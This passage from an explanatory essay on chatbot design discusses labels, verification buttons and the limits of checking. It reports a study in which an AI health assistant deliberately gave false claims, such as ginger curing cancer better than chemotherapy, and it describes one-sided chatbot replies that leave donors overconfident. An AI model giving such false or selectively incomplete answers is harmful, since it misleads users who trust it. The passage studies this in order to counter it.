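Neither the general warning nor the card shows people what the chatbot has left out. A more useful card might also name the sources the chatbot searches, for example "This chatbot uses only the charity's own website". The donor would then at least know that she needs to look beyond that website.

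### Giving people a way to check

People enjoying a conversation may not think to look further. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what participants believed was a new AI health assistant, which gave them false information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

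The assistant was either more or less conversational, and each participant had one of four checking options:

- no way to check the answer
- an icon warning that it might be wrong
- a button they could click to check it
- a button they had to click before continuing

Extra rapport had no clear effect on persuasion in the experiments on conspiracy theories, but in this study people found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The researchers think a conversational style makes people less likely to see the assistant as a machine that lacks human judgement. A designer who adds social content therefore has more reason to give users a way to check what the assistant tells them.

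Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the information. The warning icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of the people who had the option checked the information. Those who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so requiring the click gives a fairer test of whether checking lowers trust. Having to check every reply would be tiresome in a long conversation, so a designer could require it only before a decision, such as confirming a donation.

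Checking exposes false advice because the evidence contradicts it, but an ordinary check of a one-sided reply would confirm every claim and might make people trust the reply more. The button would have to show what the reply left out, using the contrary search and the independent sources. Even then, many people would not click it. In the earlier ten-passage example, the donor ended up 39 points too confident. If half of such donors clicked and fully corrected their view, the average error would fall to about 20 points, but the other half would still be 39 points too confident. The reply itself should therefore include the most important contrary fact.

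Relying on an AI to check claims may also weaken people's own judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real and discussed their answers with an AI. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% with its help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small and did not involve a persuasive chatbot, but it gives designers a reason to show people the passages for and against a claim, not just a verdict.
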